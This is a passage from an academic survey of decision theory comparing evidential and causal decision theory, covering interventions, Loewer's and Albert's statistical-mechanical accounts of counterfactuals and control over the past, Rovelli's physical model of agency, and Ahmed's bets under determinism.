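The same steps give 0.20 for abstaining, so smoking raises the chance of cancer by 0.12. The evidential prediction is 0.26 for both acts, because the gene protects most smokers. Conditioning can therefore hide a real effect as well as suggest a false one. Stern thinks EDT seems to recommend smoking to a woman who enjoys it, since the act and the illness are probabilistically independent for her. Under CDT, she should weigh her enjoyment against the extra risk.

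Applying the do operator requires knowing the direction of the arrows as well as the probabilities. Suppose that in the prize example someone waits to see which box the model opens and quickly puts the prize there. The records would look the same, with a prize in every opened box, but the arrow would run from the choice to the location of the prize. Opening a box would then guarantee finding the prize, so the probability would be 1 even under do(opens 1).

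The expression do(A) stands for replacing one probability distribution with another. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, warns against reading it as a fact the agent might learn, and credits Hitchcock with the point that do(A) is not an event in the original probability space. But one can get the same numbers by conditioning if the graph has an extra variable for the intervention. This variable has an arrow into smoking and is connected to other variables only through smoking. Its values are "make her smoke", "make her abstain" and "leave her alone". Conditioning on "make her smoke" gives 0.32, as before. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, defends the general thesis that probabilities after an intervention can be considered conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

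### What entitles an agent to cut the arrow

The deluded model is a weaker argument against EDT than it first appears. Its random choice did not depend on where the prize was, so a follower of EDT who knows how she chooses would also put her chance of success at 0.5. The model went wrong because it applied the expert's probabilities to its own act. The smoker's case is different because the gene may influence her behaviour, so she needs a reason to leave that influence out of her calculation.

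Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argue that much of the debate between EDT and CDT is misplaced, because it depends on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. In passages that Stern quotes, they say that both sides can calculate expected utility in the same ordinary way. The sides disagree about whether a decision involves an intervention. A defender of CDT thinks it does, so the smoker should condition on the intervention, which gives her no evidence about her genes. A defender of EDT thinks it doesn't, and that her smoking is one more act of the kind the statistics describe. On Glymour and Meek's view, what she ought to do depends on how she believes her act comes about.

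In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), Hitchcock revisits this proposal and draws from it, among other lessons, that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions. He extends the method to exotic cases with crystal balls and time travellers. Stern also attributes to him the view that a causal model should make explicit what we assume about a decision problem and what question we are asking. Pearl goes further than Glymour and Meek and considers it common sense that an agent should regard herself as intervening in every genuine decision.

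An obvious objection is that an agent's choice comes from her upbringing, desires and genes, which are the influences that the do-operator cuts. Nothing intervenes from outside when she decides. If an intervention had to be uncaused, human choices would probably never qualify.

In Stern's version, an intervention is a cause of the act that affects the other variables in the causal graph only through the act, and that is independent of the act's other causes. It can have causes of its own, provided they don't connect it to the rest of the graph. Stern's example is Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a Halloween zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so people with yellowish skin are more likely to be tired. Moriah's decision to colour her skin has plenty of causes, but iron deficiency isn't one of them, so she can ignore the correlation with fatigue.

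This reply works for Moriah's iron levels but does not show that every choice is an intervention. Stern adds that children with a weird obsession with Halloween tend to have yellowish skin and to be ostracised at school, although the skin colour does not cause the ostracism. Moriah does not know whether she has this obsession, and if she does, it may be why she wants to colour her skin. Her decision is then an intervention with respect to iron deficiency but perhaps not with respect to the obsession. The smoker's decision is similar if the gene gives her an urge that influences what she decides, because the arrow from the gene then runs into the decision.

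An intervention can also be *soft*, changing the probability of an act without cutting it off from its usual causes. When a smoker partly resists her urge, her decision may be closer to a soft intervention, and her act would then still be some evidence about the gene.

Pearl's view, then, seems to be false as a general claim about what agents should believe. Someone who thinks that the gene influences her decision cannot consistently think that the decision is independent of the gene. Defenders of CDT can avoid this problem by reading do(A) as a supposition that the act is performed, not a description of what causes it. The smoker can then use the operator to ask what difference smoking would make, while admitting that the gene inclines her to smoke. But the two sides then disagree about which supposition should guide a decision, and Glymour and Meek hoped to replace that disagreement with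 a question of fact.

Independence from the hidden fact is not enough either. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* describes a case in which a person facing Newcomb's boxes might take one box because of her general disposition to follow CDT or EDT, or because of random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles. The fluctuations have nothing to do with her disposition, so they count as interventions in the technical sense. But if she evaluates taking one box by conditioning on them, she learns what to expect if her arm twitches, which she cannot decide to make happen. Stern therefore requires that the agent believe the intention she forms by deliberating is itself one of the outside causes of her act.

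### Newcomb's problem and partial confidence

Stern thinks that some versions of Newcomb's problem fail this condition. If the predictor is right in every possible case, not just every case so far, nothing can make the act depart from the prediction. The agent's intention therefore can't be an outside cause, and she should follow EDT and take one box. Stern says the same about a predictor who is right 95% of the time if the errors are pure chance, meaning each act has a 95% chance of matching the prediction whatever the agent intends. Taking one box is then worth $950,000 on average, and taking both is worth $51,000.

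In a third version, the predictor is again right 95% of the time but errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The errors have an outside cause, but it is not the agent's deliberation, so she still has no reason to think she is an exception. An unreliable predictor is not enough to justify treating her choice as an intervention. Defenders of CDT who treat do(A) as a supposition will not accept this, because in all three versions the money is already either in the box or not.

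Many agents will be unsure whether they are intervening. Stern first considers a rule that averages the values from CDT and EDT, weighted by the agent's credence that her choice is an intervention. With a 95% reliable predictor, taking both boxes gains her $1,000 if she is intervening and costs her $899,000 if she isn't. Under this rule, she should take both only if her credence that she is intervening exceeds 899/900, or about 99.9%, so a small doubt would be enough to make a two-boxer switch to taking one box.

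Stern rejects the averaging rule because it treats all failures to intervene alike. Moriah is unsure whether a Halloween obsession is causing her decision, so the rule makes her give some weight to the purely evidential prediction. That prediction includes the correlation between yellowish skin and fatigue, which she knows is irrelevant. Under Stern's final rule, she evaluates the *intention* to colour her skin under each hypothesis about what causes that intention, and weights the results by her credence in each hypothesis. The risk of being ostracised then counts to the extent that she thinks an obsession may be causing her intention, and fatigue does not count at all.

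This seems to be the right repair, but like Eells's metatickle defence, it depends on self-knowledge. Eells's smoker had to know her urge. Under Stern's rule, she must have reasonable credences about whether the gene influences the intention she forms, which may be even harder to judge by introspection.

### When the best act is to leave things alone

If Glymour and Meek are right, a follower of EDT can reach the same recommendations as CDT by conditioning on the right event. Vassend argues that EDT still cannot represent some ordinary reasoning, even when it is refined to hold common causes fixed.

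Suppose a computer works well but sometimes freezes, and its owner knows nothing about repairs. She should leave it alone, because tampering with it will lower the chance that it works, while leaving it alone will not change that chance. Vassend models such a system as two parts, the first of which normally follows the state of the second, and the system works only if the two match. If the second part is equally likely to be in either of two states and the first matches it 90% of the time, the system works 90% of the time. Forcing the first part into a fixed state breaks the link between them, so the system works only half the time.

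In the interventionist framework, both reasons are easy to state. Tampering cuts an arrow, and leaving the system alone keeps the graph and its probabilities as they were. EDT uses only conditional credences, so "leaving the system alone makes no difference" would most naturally mean that the owner's credence that the system will work stays the same when she supposes that she leaves it alone. But her unconditional credence is an average over everything she might do. If she is 80% likely to leave the system alone and 20% likely to tamper, that average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Supposing that she leaves the system alone therefore raises her credence from 0.82 to 0.9. An average that gives weight to lower values is always below the highest one, so the two reasons cannot both hold in these terms. Holding a common cause fixed does not help, because her act and the computer's behaviour have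 no common cause here.

The contradiction arises only if she gives some credence to tampering, although Vassend does not state this in the proof. If she is certain that she will leave the computer alone, the average has only one term, and both reasons can be true. She would then need conditional credences for acts she is certain not to perform, which Vassend's framework allows. But someone who is still deciding is rarely certain, so the argument applies to most real cases.

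EDT still recommends the right act in this example, since 0.9 is higher than 0.5. Vassend replies that a theory of rational action should also capture the reasons for an act, particularly when the agent has no precise probabilities and can only reason from the two general claims. A follower of EDT could instead drop the first claim and accept that leaving the computer alone raises her credence that it will work. Vassend objects that if the computer has failed about once every three weeks, a credence of 2/3 that the coming week will be trouble-free is natural, but under EDT the owner must take into account that she might tamper with it.

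That drawback seems small. The computer's record comes from a period when nobody was tampering with it, so the record supports a credence of 2/3 *given* that she leaves the computer alone. If she might open the case with a screwdriver, her overall credence should be lower. Vassend is right that comparing an act with the undisturbed system uses causal information that a single set of conditional credences does not express. EDT would need one distribution for the system by itself and another for the system with the agent acting on it to represent that information, and Vassend sees no evidentialist reason to keep both. But the example does not show that refined EDT chooses the wrong act.

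### One act or a whole policy

Most agents, like the model pulling arms, make more than one choice. An agent who treats her acts as evidence must then decide whether to condition on her next act alone or on her whole *policy*, a plan that specifies what she would do after every possible course of events. Everitt and colleagues show that these are two different versions of EDT.

Their example is a parasite that makes people fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If she doesn't, she may later meet a kitten and have to decide whether to pet it. The illness is worth −10 to her, paying the doctor −4, and petting a kitten 1. To simplify the case with invented probabilities, suppose that half of all people have the parasite, that only 20% of those who would refuse to pet a kitten have it, and that kittens are rare. An agent who conditions on single acts has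 no evidence yet about whether she has the parasite. She expects to lose about 5 if she doesn't see the doctor, so she pays for the visit.

An agent who conditions on her policy reasons differently. She knows that she would refuse to pet a kitten, because petting it would be bad news. She already counts this as evidence that she doesn't have the parasite, so her credence that she has it falls to 0.2, her expected loss falls to 2, and she does not see the doctor. She is reassured by a refusal that she will probably never have to make, and she plans to refuse only because refusing would be reassuring.

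CDT does not divide in this way. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next act. A future act set by intervention carries no evidence about the hidden state, and it comes too late to influence the next observation.

For CDT, the timing of an act can still matter a lot. In another of their examples, an agent facing Newcomb's problem can first pay $300,000 for a contract that will fine her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. A follower of CDT signs if the predictor hasn't yet made the prediction, because the contract can influence it, but refuses afterward. A follower of either version of EDT doesn't need the contract, since she will take one box anyway.

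Past acts need separate treatment. Ortega (2015), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, says that an agent must update differently on its actions and its observations, and in the later work on self-delusion, a model treats all of its own past choices as interventions. Everitt and colleagues describe a causal agent who intervenes only on her next act and still uses her past acts as evidence. Both approaches can be right, because the agents' past acts had different causes. The model that pulled arm 3 did so without the expert's knowledge of the best arm, so its pulls are not evidence about which arm is best. A woman who has petted every kitten she ever met may have done so because of the parasite, and she would be unwise to ignore that when she decides whether to see a doctor.

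## A decision described by statistical physics: holding the brain's macrostate fixed

The do-operator predicts the result of an act by cutting the act off from its usual causes, but a real decision remains connected to the brain that produces it. In *Counterfactuals and the second law*, Loewer proposes a method that keeps this connection. He holds fixed the large-scale condition of the world, including that of the agent's brain, and changes just enough microscopic detail for her to decide differently, without breaking the laws of physics. The method comes from statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of large systems from the motions of their particles.

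### Ice cubes and the early universe

A *microstate* is the exact physical state of a system, which in classical mechanics means the position and momentum of every particle. A *macrostate* is a coarse description that many microstates share, such as the temperature and density in each small region. For example, a glass of warm water with an ice cube in it could be in any of countless microstates that have the same macrostate.

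*Entropy* measures how many microstates share a macrostate. Strictly, it measures the volume they take up in the space of possible states, since there are infinitely many. Nearly all the microstates of an ice cube in warm water lead to melted ice, which has higher entropy. If every microstate is equally likely, the ice will almost certainly melt. The laws of motion also permit the ice cube to grow, but only from very few microstates.

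However, these laws work equally well in both directions of time, so the same reasoning run backward implies that the ice cube almost certainly formed by itself out of lukewarm water. Building on Albert's *Time and Chance* (2000), Loewer solves this by adding two claims to the laws of motion. The *past hypothesis* is that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy. The *statistical postulate* is that every microstate compatible with that beginning was equally likely. Together, these claims imply that ice cubes will melt and that they probably came from freezers.

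Loewer assumes that the laws are deterministic, so the exact microstate at one time fixes what happens at every other time. The macrostate leaves more open. Today's macrostate may leave substantial chances of both rain and no rain tomorrow, for example, so large-scale histories branch towards the future. They branch much less towards the past, because the present contains many records of earlier events, such as footprints and photographs, and no comparable records of later ones.

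### The decision conditional

Loewer uses these probabilities to say when a prediction about a decision is true:

"If I decided D at time t, the probability of B would be x" is true when P(B | M(t) and D(t)) = x.

M(t) is the macrostate of the whole world at t, including the agent's brain, and P is the probability given the laws and the past hypothesis. This is a fixed-state prediction with M(t) as the state s. For example, if a woman decides to bet that a coin will land heads, the probability that she wins is 0.5, because that is the probability of heads given the macrostate and her decision.

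For this definition, Loewer assumes that a decision is a brain event that is smaller than a macroscopic event, has some positive probability, and correlates with bodily movements. A decision is available to someone if it is compatible with the macrostate of her brain. He also assumes that people directly control which decision they make, "perhaps" as a fiction, and that all the available decisions are equally likely given the macrostate. In a note he admits that equal likelihood is "certainly false", but he thinks the simplification does no harm. It doesn't affect the conditional itself, which takes the decision as given, but it does matter for an agent who doesn't know the macrostate, as the smoker's case will show.

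### A world with eight microstates

Suppose a woman at the kerb is deciding whether to wave at a taxi, and the macrostate of her small world contains eight equally likely microstates. Four lead her to wave and four lead her to keep her hand down. It rained this morning, and the puddles are part of the macrostate. At dawn, a particular air molecule was on either the left or right side of the street, and no record of its position remains.

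| Microstate | Decision | Does the taxi stop? | Did it rain? | Molecule at dawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wave | Yes | Yes | Left |
| 2 | Wave | Yes | Yes | Left |
| 3 | Wave | Yes | Yes | Left |
| 4 | Wave | No | Yes | Left |
| 5 | Hand down | Yes | Yes | Right |
| 6 | Hand down | No | Yes | Right |
| 7 | Hand down | No | Yes | Right |
| 8 | Hand down | No | Yes | Right |

Loewer's conditional gives the taxi a probability of 0.75 of stopping if she waves and 0.25 if she doesn't. The probability that it rained is 1 either way. Her decision therefore makes a difference to the future but not to the recorded past, although the same rule gives both probabilities. Loewer thinks this is why people can affect the future but not the past.

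The molecule is an exception. The probability that it was on the left is 1 if she waves and 0 if she doesn't, although waving cannot change where the molecule was that morning. An interventionist prediction would be 0.5 for both decisions. The predictions differ because the earlier arrangement of particles causes both her decision and the molecule's position, and the macrostate doesn't specify that arrangement. Holding the macrostate fixed gives the same result as an intervention for recorded facts, but not for every microscopic fact. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*, Heitmann (2024) connects the two frameworks by extending causal models to results that are only probable, then uses Loewer's conditional to recover the direction of the arrows in a causal graph.

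A finer description changes the predictions, though it might seem to solve the problem of the molecule. Suppose a better instrument can show whether the microstate is one of 1, 2, 5 and 6 or one of 3, 4, 7 and 8. Both decisions are still possible in each group. In the first group, the taxi stops with probability 1 if she waves and 0.5 if she doesn't. In the second, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0. Averaging over the groups gives 0.75 and 0.25 again.

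But to hold the molecule's position fixed as well, the description must separate microstates 1 to 4 from microstates 5 to 8. If the actual microstate is one of 1 to 4, the prediction for waving is still 0.75. No microstate in that group leads her to keep her hand down, so the prediction for that decision would require dividing zero by zero and is undefined.

An agent can therefore hold fixed as fine a description as she likes, provided it leaves some probability for every decision she is comparing. Within that limit, finer descriptions can give better predictions. Statistical mechanics does not determine exactly how fine the description should be. Loewer concedes that the notion of a macrostate is vague and that many precise versions would work equally well in statistical mechanics. If two versions gave different chances in the taxi example, the conditional would have a definite truth value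 only once someone had chosen between them.

Predictions can become unhelpful before they become undefined. Suppose someone loves vanilla so much that only one in a million of the microstates compatible with her brain's macrostate leads her to decide on chocolate. Those may be microstates in which something odd happens, such as a moment of confusion. The conditional would then predict what follows when a confused person orders chocolate, which is not what she wants to know. Loewer's examples exclude such cases by assuming that all decisions are equally likely, but they could be common in life.

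### Nixon's button and the lost city

Loewer designed the conditional partly to repair Lewis's account of counterfactuals. The standard test is a sentence Kit Fine raised against Lewis: "If Nixon had pushed the button, there would have been a nuclear war." Lewis looks at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which Nixon pushes it. He argues that they match our history until a tiny violation of natural law, a "small miracle", leads Nixon to decide to push. Undoing every trace of the push afterwards would take a big miracle, so in these worlds the war follows.

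Elga uses statistical mechanics to show that Lewis's analysis fails in many cases involving irreversible processes. As Loewer explains it, there is a possible world with a past in which entropy falls until particles happen to form a Nixon pushing the nuclear button. A small miracle just afterwards makes everything match our actual history, with no nuclear war. By Lewis's criteria, that world is at least as similar to ours as the one with the war.

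Loewer's method avoids the problem by using probabilities instead of similarity. To work out what would have happened if Nixon had pushed the button, Loewer finds the latest time at which the decision was still open to Nixon and supposes that Nixon then decides to push it and does so. Given the macrostate at that time and the usual assumptions about missiles, war is very probable. Earlier events that left records stay about as probable as they were. If Nixon's aide Alexander Haig had arranged to monitor Nixon's brain and disconnect the button as soon as Nixon decided to push it, the prediction would be very different.

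The example of Atlantis tests whether a present decision can change the probability of a past event. Suppose that Atlantis existed but that every large-scale trace of it has disappeared. Given today's macrostate, its existence is then very improbable, say one in a million, and remains so if someone decides to lift a finger. Loewer concludes that lifting a finger does not alter the probability of Atlantis. But he also notes a strange consequence, that although Atlantis did exist in this story, it probably would not have existed if he had lifted his left hand instead of his right.

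Loewer finds this odd but not unsettling, because it gives nobody control over the past. It does seem harmless for choosing between acts, since the chance of Atlantis is equally small for both and so gives no reason to prefer either.

Microscopic facts about the past are harder to dismiss, because their probabilities can differ between decisions. Loewer accepts that if Nixon had pushed the button, the past would certainly have been different in some microscopic respects. But he argues that control requires a correlation between deciding that something be so and its being so, and that the agent must know about the correlation or have reason to believe in it. He thinks it immensely implausible that any past microstate correlates with decisions in this way. In any case, nobody knows which microscopic facts go with which decisions.

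This is convincing for real air molecules, but it makes the lack of control depend on ignorance. Suppose someone reliable tells the woman at the kerb that the molecule was on the left in every microstate in which she waves. If she now waves so that the molecule will have been on the left, she seems to meet both of Loewer's requirements, and he would have to say that she controls where it was at dawn. It is more natural to say that she has found a way to learn where it was. Bets on what was already settled in the past rely on the same kind of known connection.

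Loewer's *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus* (2020) applies the framework to free will. Loewer and Albert call the combination of laws, past hypothesis and statistical postulate "the Mentaculus". According to the consequence argument, if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws and the distant past, neither of which is up to us, so our acts aren't up to us either. Loewer bases his reply on a physical account of what we can and cannot influence.

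### The part of the macrostate an agent can know

The conditional uses the actual macrostate, and nobody knows more than a small part of it. Loewer anticipates the objection that such facts are too obscure to guide decisions. He replies that people know, for example, that fresh snow will probably melt by evening, because they know that the temperature is above freezing and most of the rest of the macrostate is irrelevant to melting snow. If K is the small, relevant part of the macrostate that an agent knows, then P(B | K and D) will usually be close to P(B | M and D). Loewer attributes this to the many nearly isolated processes in our world. He holds no finer detail than the macrostate fixed because he considers it a natural limit on the information people can get.

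The reply is less successful when the unknown part is inside the agent and bears on what she cares about. Whether the smoker has the gene is presumably part of her macrostate, since nearly all her cells would contain it and a laboratory could detect it. According to Loewer's conditional, the probability that she has the gene is therefore the same whether she decides to smoke or abstain. It is 1 if she has the gene and 0 if she doesn't. But she doesn't know which, so she must average over both possibilities, and the conditional does not specify the weights.

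EDT and CDT still supply different weights, so Loewer's physics does not settle their dispute. It would be settled in this case if both decisions were equally likely in every macrostate, an assumption Loewer calls certainly false. Smoking would then be no evidence about the gene, and the weights would match. In Newcomb's problem, the same assumption would mean that a predictor who knew only the macrostate could do no better than chance.

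### Albert's version and influence over the past

*The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (Loew 2016) presents Albert's version, which does not hold the present macrostate fixed. We consider a state of the world that is as similar as possible to the actual one except that the agent decides differently. This state must be compatible with the past hypothesis, and we use the laws to work out its future and past. Albert also adopts a "fiction of agency", in which a person has direct control over only a small part of the present, such as a region of her brain or the positions of her hands and feet.

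A person who once visited Paris may have memories, photographs and credit card receipts of the trip. If she decides to snap her fingers, these records remain, and given the past hypothesis they make it very probable that she went to Paris. Her decision therefore does not influence whether she went. Without the past hypothesis, even a small change to the present would probably imply a past of higher entropy, in which the photographs had formed by chance and recorded no real event.

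Events without records are not protected in this way. *Backward Causation* (Stradis 2022) reconstructs Albert's reasoning about Atlantis. In the example, Atlantis existed but left no traces, and a person has just kept her fingers still. The most similar state in which she snaps them also contains no traces of Atlantis, so in that case Atlantis probably did not exist. Its existence therefore seems to depend on her keeping still, which on this account means that she probably caused it. Loewer's method gave Atlantis the same small probability whatever she decided. Albert's test produces the dependence because it compares a fact about the actual past with what would probably have been true if she had snapped her fingers.

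Albert accepts that people may influence the past in such cases, but he denies that they control it, because they could never know when they had this influence or which decision would have which result.

Stradis raises the objection that on this account influence over the past would be everywhere. Suppose a carp splashed in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty and left no trace. The argument about Atlantis applies to the carp, and to every other minor event that left no record. Stradis defends Albert by arguing that such events do leave records, which only seem to vanish. The splash makes a circular wave, the wave startles a dragonfly, a frog catches the dragonfly, and the frog is well fed. Nobody would take a well-fed frog as evidence of a carp, and each record is unreliable on its own. But the records multiply as they spread, and Stradis thinks that together they still make the splash highly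 probable.

This may save Albert's account from the carp, but Stradis gives no calculation showing that the records multiply fast enough to make up for their growing unreliability. He also admits that some microscopic events, such as the fall of a dust particle on Mars, may leave too few records, but he regards these as outside ordinary talk about causes.

Other critics describe cases in which the agent knows how her decision relates to the past. In an example Loew quotes from the philosopher Mathias Frisch, a pianist is playing a piece in which one part repeats before the second ending, and she isn't sure whether she has already repeated it. She decides to play the second ending. Since she knows the piece well, her decision is good evidence that she has already played the part once. If no other records settle the matter, what she played in the past depends on what she decides now, and she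 can know this.

One of Albert's two replies is that if her decision is a record of what she played, another person's decision could be a record of it too. The two decisions would then correlate, and we could not treat both people as deciding freely. Loew answers with the example of two experienced firefighters who notice the same signs of danger and both decide to leave a building. Their decisions correlate, but each still seems to be in control.

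Albert's other reply is that the pianist cannot exploit the connection. If someone offers her a million dollars if she has already played the part, and she chooses the second ending for the money, her choice is no longer evidence about what she played. Loew finds this more plausible but asks why changing the reason for a decision should break its connection with the past but not with the future. Albert's reply seems to assume that reasons come before decisions, and he wants to explain the asymmetry without assuming this.

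Loew also argues that the past hypothesis adds nothing to Albert's account of control. If ignorance explains why nobody controls whether Atlantis existed, it would equally explain why nobody controls whether Rome existed, even if Rome's existence depended on someone's snapping her fingers. He suggests evaluating counterfactuals without the past hypothesis. Almost any small change to the present would then imply a very different past, so no connection between a decision and the past would be stable enough to use. Loew seems to be right that Albert's replies could explain the lack of control without the past hypothesis. But Rome's existence would then depend on the movement of a finger, which is much harder to accept than the same claim about a city that left no trace.

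Fernandes (2013), in *Time, Flies, and Why We Can't Control the Past*, presents a case in which Albert's account implies that we can control the past as well as influence it. In Stradis's version, an expert fly-swatter swats almost exactly when a fly has just passed her face. A camera records where the fly was, and a screen shows the picture a moment later, as she swats. She gets a reward if the fly passed her. Her behaviour and the picture are supposed to be the only records of the fly, so if she had kept still, the fly would probably not have been there, and she would have lost the reward. Stradis replies that there would be many other records, including traces in her brain, light leaving through the window and currents in the air. These make the fly's position almost independent of what she does now. If there were no such records, she wouldn't know that, so Albert could still appeal to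 her ignorance.

### Starting from deliberation

Loewer's version can deal with the pianist and the fly more simply. If the present macrostate includes traces of a past event, holding the macrostate fixed gives that event the same probability whatever the agent decides. In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes objects that Loewer has not justified holding the macrostate fixed. Doing so rules out any correlation between the microscopic change that makes up a decision and the surrounding environment, and such correlations might exist.

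In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* (2024), Fernandes adds that Loewer's assumptions about decisions build in an unexplained difference between past and future. The woman at the kerb shows how this might happen. Both decisions are compatible with the macrostate just before she decides, but a second later her arm is up or down, and the macrostate reveals what she decided. Loewer already treats the two directions of time differently when he assumes that earlier macrostates leave decisions open.

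Holding recent conditions fixed can also require strange behaviour. Suppose Clare reliably meets a friend at a café, and the friend wonders what would have happened if Clare had not arrived. If everything stays the same until the last moment, Clare must inexplicably swerve past the door. Fernandes would instead go back to the most recent time when Clare's arrival was still quite uncertain, ideally with a probability near 0.5. At that point Clare might still have slipped in the bath, in which case the friend could expect a message explaining her absence.

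Her method lets some of the past vary with the supposition, so it is useful for drawing inferences but does not always show what a person controls. On this method, for example, if the expert had not swatted, there would probably have been no fly, because the two possibilities diverge before the fly arrives. Fernandes concludes that no single kind of counterfactual can serve both purposes, which seems right for decisions too. Someone deciding whether to refuse a job should let her motives vary when she asks what refusing would reveal about her, but usually not when she asks what it would lead to.

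Fernandes explains control in terms of deliberation. On her account, A is a cause of B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B would be good evidence of B when she decides through *proper deliberation*. In proper deliberation, deciding on an option is good evidence that it will happen, but the agent's evidence does not yet settle what she will decide or whether B is true.

Her example is Tamsin, who usually takes her umbrella when she sees rain. Tamsin's decision to take it is then evidence of rain, though taking it doesn't cause rain. If she has seen the rain, her evidence already settles that it is raining, so she cannot properly deliberate about taking the umbrella in order to make it rain. If she hasn't seen the weather or learned about it in some other way, her decision is not evidence of rain, because nothing connects the two. She can, however, properly decide to take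 the umbrella in order to stay dry, and her decision is good evidence that she will.

Fernandes generalises this with the screening-off argument that Eells used to defend EDT. Correlations between decisions and the past run through beliefs, desires and other states that the agent has while she deliberates, and those states already give her evidence about the past. The account therefore faces the same objection, that people may not know what state they are in. Fernandes replies that a state can be part of an agent's evidence if it is accessible to her, even if she doesn't notice it or see what it implies. This requirement is weaker than Eells's, but it still isn't always met. If a gene worked through a state the agent could not access, her decision might be evidence about the gene during proper deliberation. Fernandes thinks that if the correlation is only partial, the decision does not settle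 whether the agent has the gene, so no causal relation follows. She sets aside Newcomb's infallible predictor as unrealistic, and finds it plausible that the case involves backward causation.

Fernandes traces the direction of control to memory. People remember their past decisions, so they cannot deliberate about them, but they have nothing like memories of their future decisions. Deliberation therefore comes before decision. The states that connect a decision with the past occur during deliberation, and those that connect it with the future come later. Like Loewer and Albert, Fernandes relates this difference to entropy, but for her the agent's evidence matters more than the macrostate of the world.

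### A physical model of choosing

Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, asks what physical conditions make it possible to choose between several futures. For Rovelli, when we call something an agent, we ignore some of the physics behind its behaviour. In this broad sense, a meteorite that hits the Moon is an agent to someone who studies only the Moon's surface. A person is an "independent agent" because her internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. Several large-scale histories are the same until she acts and differ afterwards. Microscopic details that the large-scale description omits can determine which of these histories occurs.

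In Rovelli's model, a hot body represents the agent and N colder bodies, which start with the same average energy, represent the world. Now and then the hot body interacts with one of the cold bodies at random and passes on some heat, so that body has more energy than the other cold ones for a while. Specifying which body it is takes log₂ N bits of information. The flow of heat also increases entropy, and Rovelli argues that this increase must be larger than the information, since the information has to come from somewhere. A choice among eight alternatives, for example, produces three bits of information and so needs an entropy increase of more than three bits.

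In suitable units, the limit is:

log₂ N < r × C × (Tₐ − T_w) / T_w

Here Tₐ is the temperature of the hot body, T_w is the temperature of the cold ones, and C is the hot body's heat capacity. The factor r is the average time between interactions divided by the much longer time the hot body takes to cool. If the temperatures are equal, the right-hand side is zero and no choice is possible. Rovelli compares agency with memory, which also depends on rising entropy. In agency a system leaves a trace on the world, which is the reverse of what happens in memory.

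The model explains why such branching points towards the future, but the hot body has no aims and doesn't compare results. The model describes a physical condition that choosing has to meet, and many processes that don't involve choice meet it too.

Rovelli also considers choices that a large-scale description does settle. A chess computer follows rules, so a description that includes its program and the position on the board already fixes its move. Rovelli sees no difficulty in this and says that such a choice produces no entropy, but it is a problem for Loewer's conditional, because every other legal move then has probability zero and any prediction about it is undefined. A programmer can still work out what would happen if the computer moved its knight instead, by keeping the board as it is and letting the program's output change. The same problem arises for a person whose honesty is a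 large-scale feature of her brain and leaves no chance that she will lie to a friend. To predict what would follow if she lied, she has to let part of that macrostate vary.

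## A bet on what the past has already settled: when fixed facts determine the act

If determinism is true, every act that a person does not perform is like the honest person's lie, because yesterday's exact physical state and the laws of nature left no chance of it. People can usually ignore this, because they predict the results of their acts from a coarser description of the past that leaves all their options open, and nothing they care about depends on the finer details. The evidentialist Arif Ahmed argues against CDT using bets he devised whose payoffs do depend on those details.

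### Raising an arm

In Kment's version of the first bet, an agent who is certain of determinism must either raise her arm or keep it down. Her payoff depends on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws of nature make it inevitable that she keeps her arm down. She knows she cannot influence the past or the laws.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
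| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

A follower of CDT uses the same credence in P for both acts:

Raise: 10 × Cr(P) − 1 × (1 − Cr(P)) = 11Cr(P) − 1

Keep down: 1 × Cr(P) − 10 × (1 − Cr(P)) = 11Cr(P) − 10

Raising her arm is $9 better whatever Cr(P) is. It is also better in both columns, like taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

A follower of EDT notices that P is true exactly when she keeps her arm down, so she is certain to gain $1 if she keeps it down and to lose $1 if she raises it.

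Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep her arm down, because raising it is like betting that she is not taking that very bet. But Schwarz's intuition in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (2021) is that raising the arm is the better choice, so he does not count this bet as a serious challenge to CDT.

But CDT's $9 advantage depends on payoffs that nobody could receive. The agent could win $10 only by raising her arm when the past and the laws make her keep it down, and could lose $10 only by keeping it down when they make her raise it. Each column therefore compares a possible result with an impossible one.

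The fixed-state prediction for raising her arm given P is undefined, since she cannot raise it if P is true. CDT still needs a number for that case, and its defenders usually get one from a counterfactual. On Lewis's account, if she had raised her arm, a small miracle would have occurred just beforehand, as it would have if Nixon had pushed the button. P concerns yesterday and the *actual* laws, so it would still have been true, and she would have won $10.

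### Denying a law

The small miracle causes more trouble in Ahmed's second bet. Suppose an agent is 90% confident of a deterministic principle L, and knows that if L is true, it is a law of nature. She must affirm or deny L, and she cares only about saying something true. She cannot influence whether L is true, and her answer is not evidence about it. Surely she should affirm L. Schwarz shares Ahmed's intuition and considers this bet the real challenge.

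To see what CDT recommends with Lewis's counterfactuals, suppose she thinks she is equally likely to affirm or deny L, and that if L is false, it would be false whatever she said. (These figures are invented.)

| Actual situation | Credence | If she affirmed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she affirms it | 0.45 | She would be right | She would be right |
| L is true and she denies it | 0.45 | She would be wrong | She would be wrong |
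| L is false | 0.10 | She would be wrong | She would be right |

In the first row, denying L would have taken a small miracle, which would have broken L and made the denial true. In the second row, affirming L would have taken a miracle, and the affirmation would have been false. Denying L therefore has a value of 0.55 and affirming it 0.45. Kment proves that on these assumptions denying L never has the lower value, however confident she is of L.

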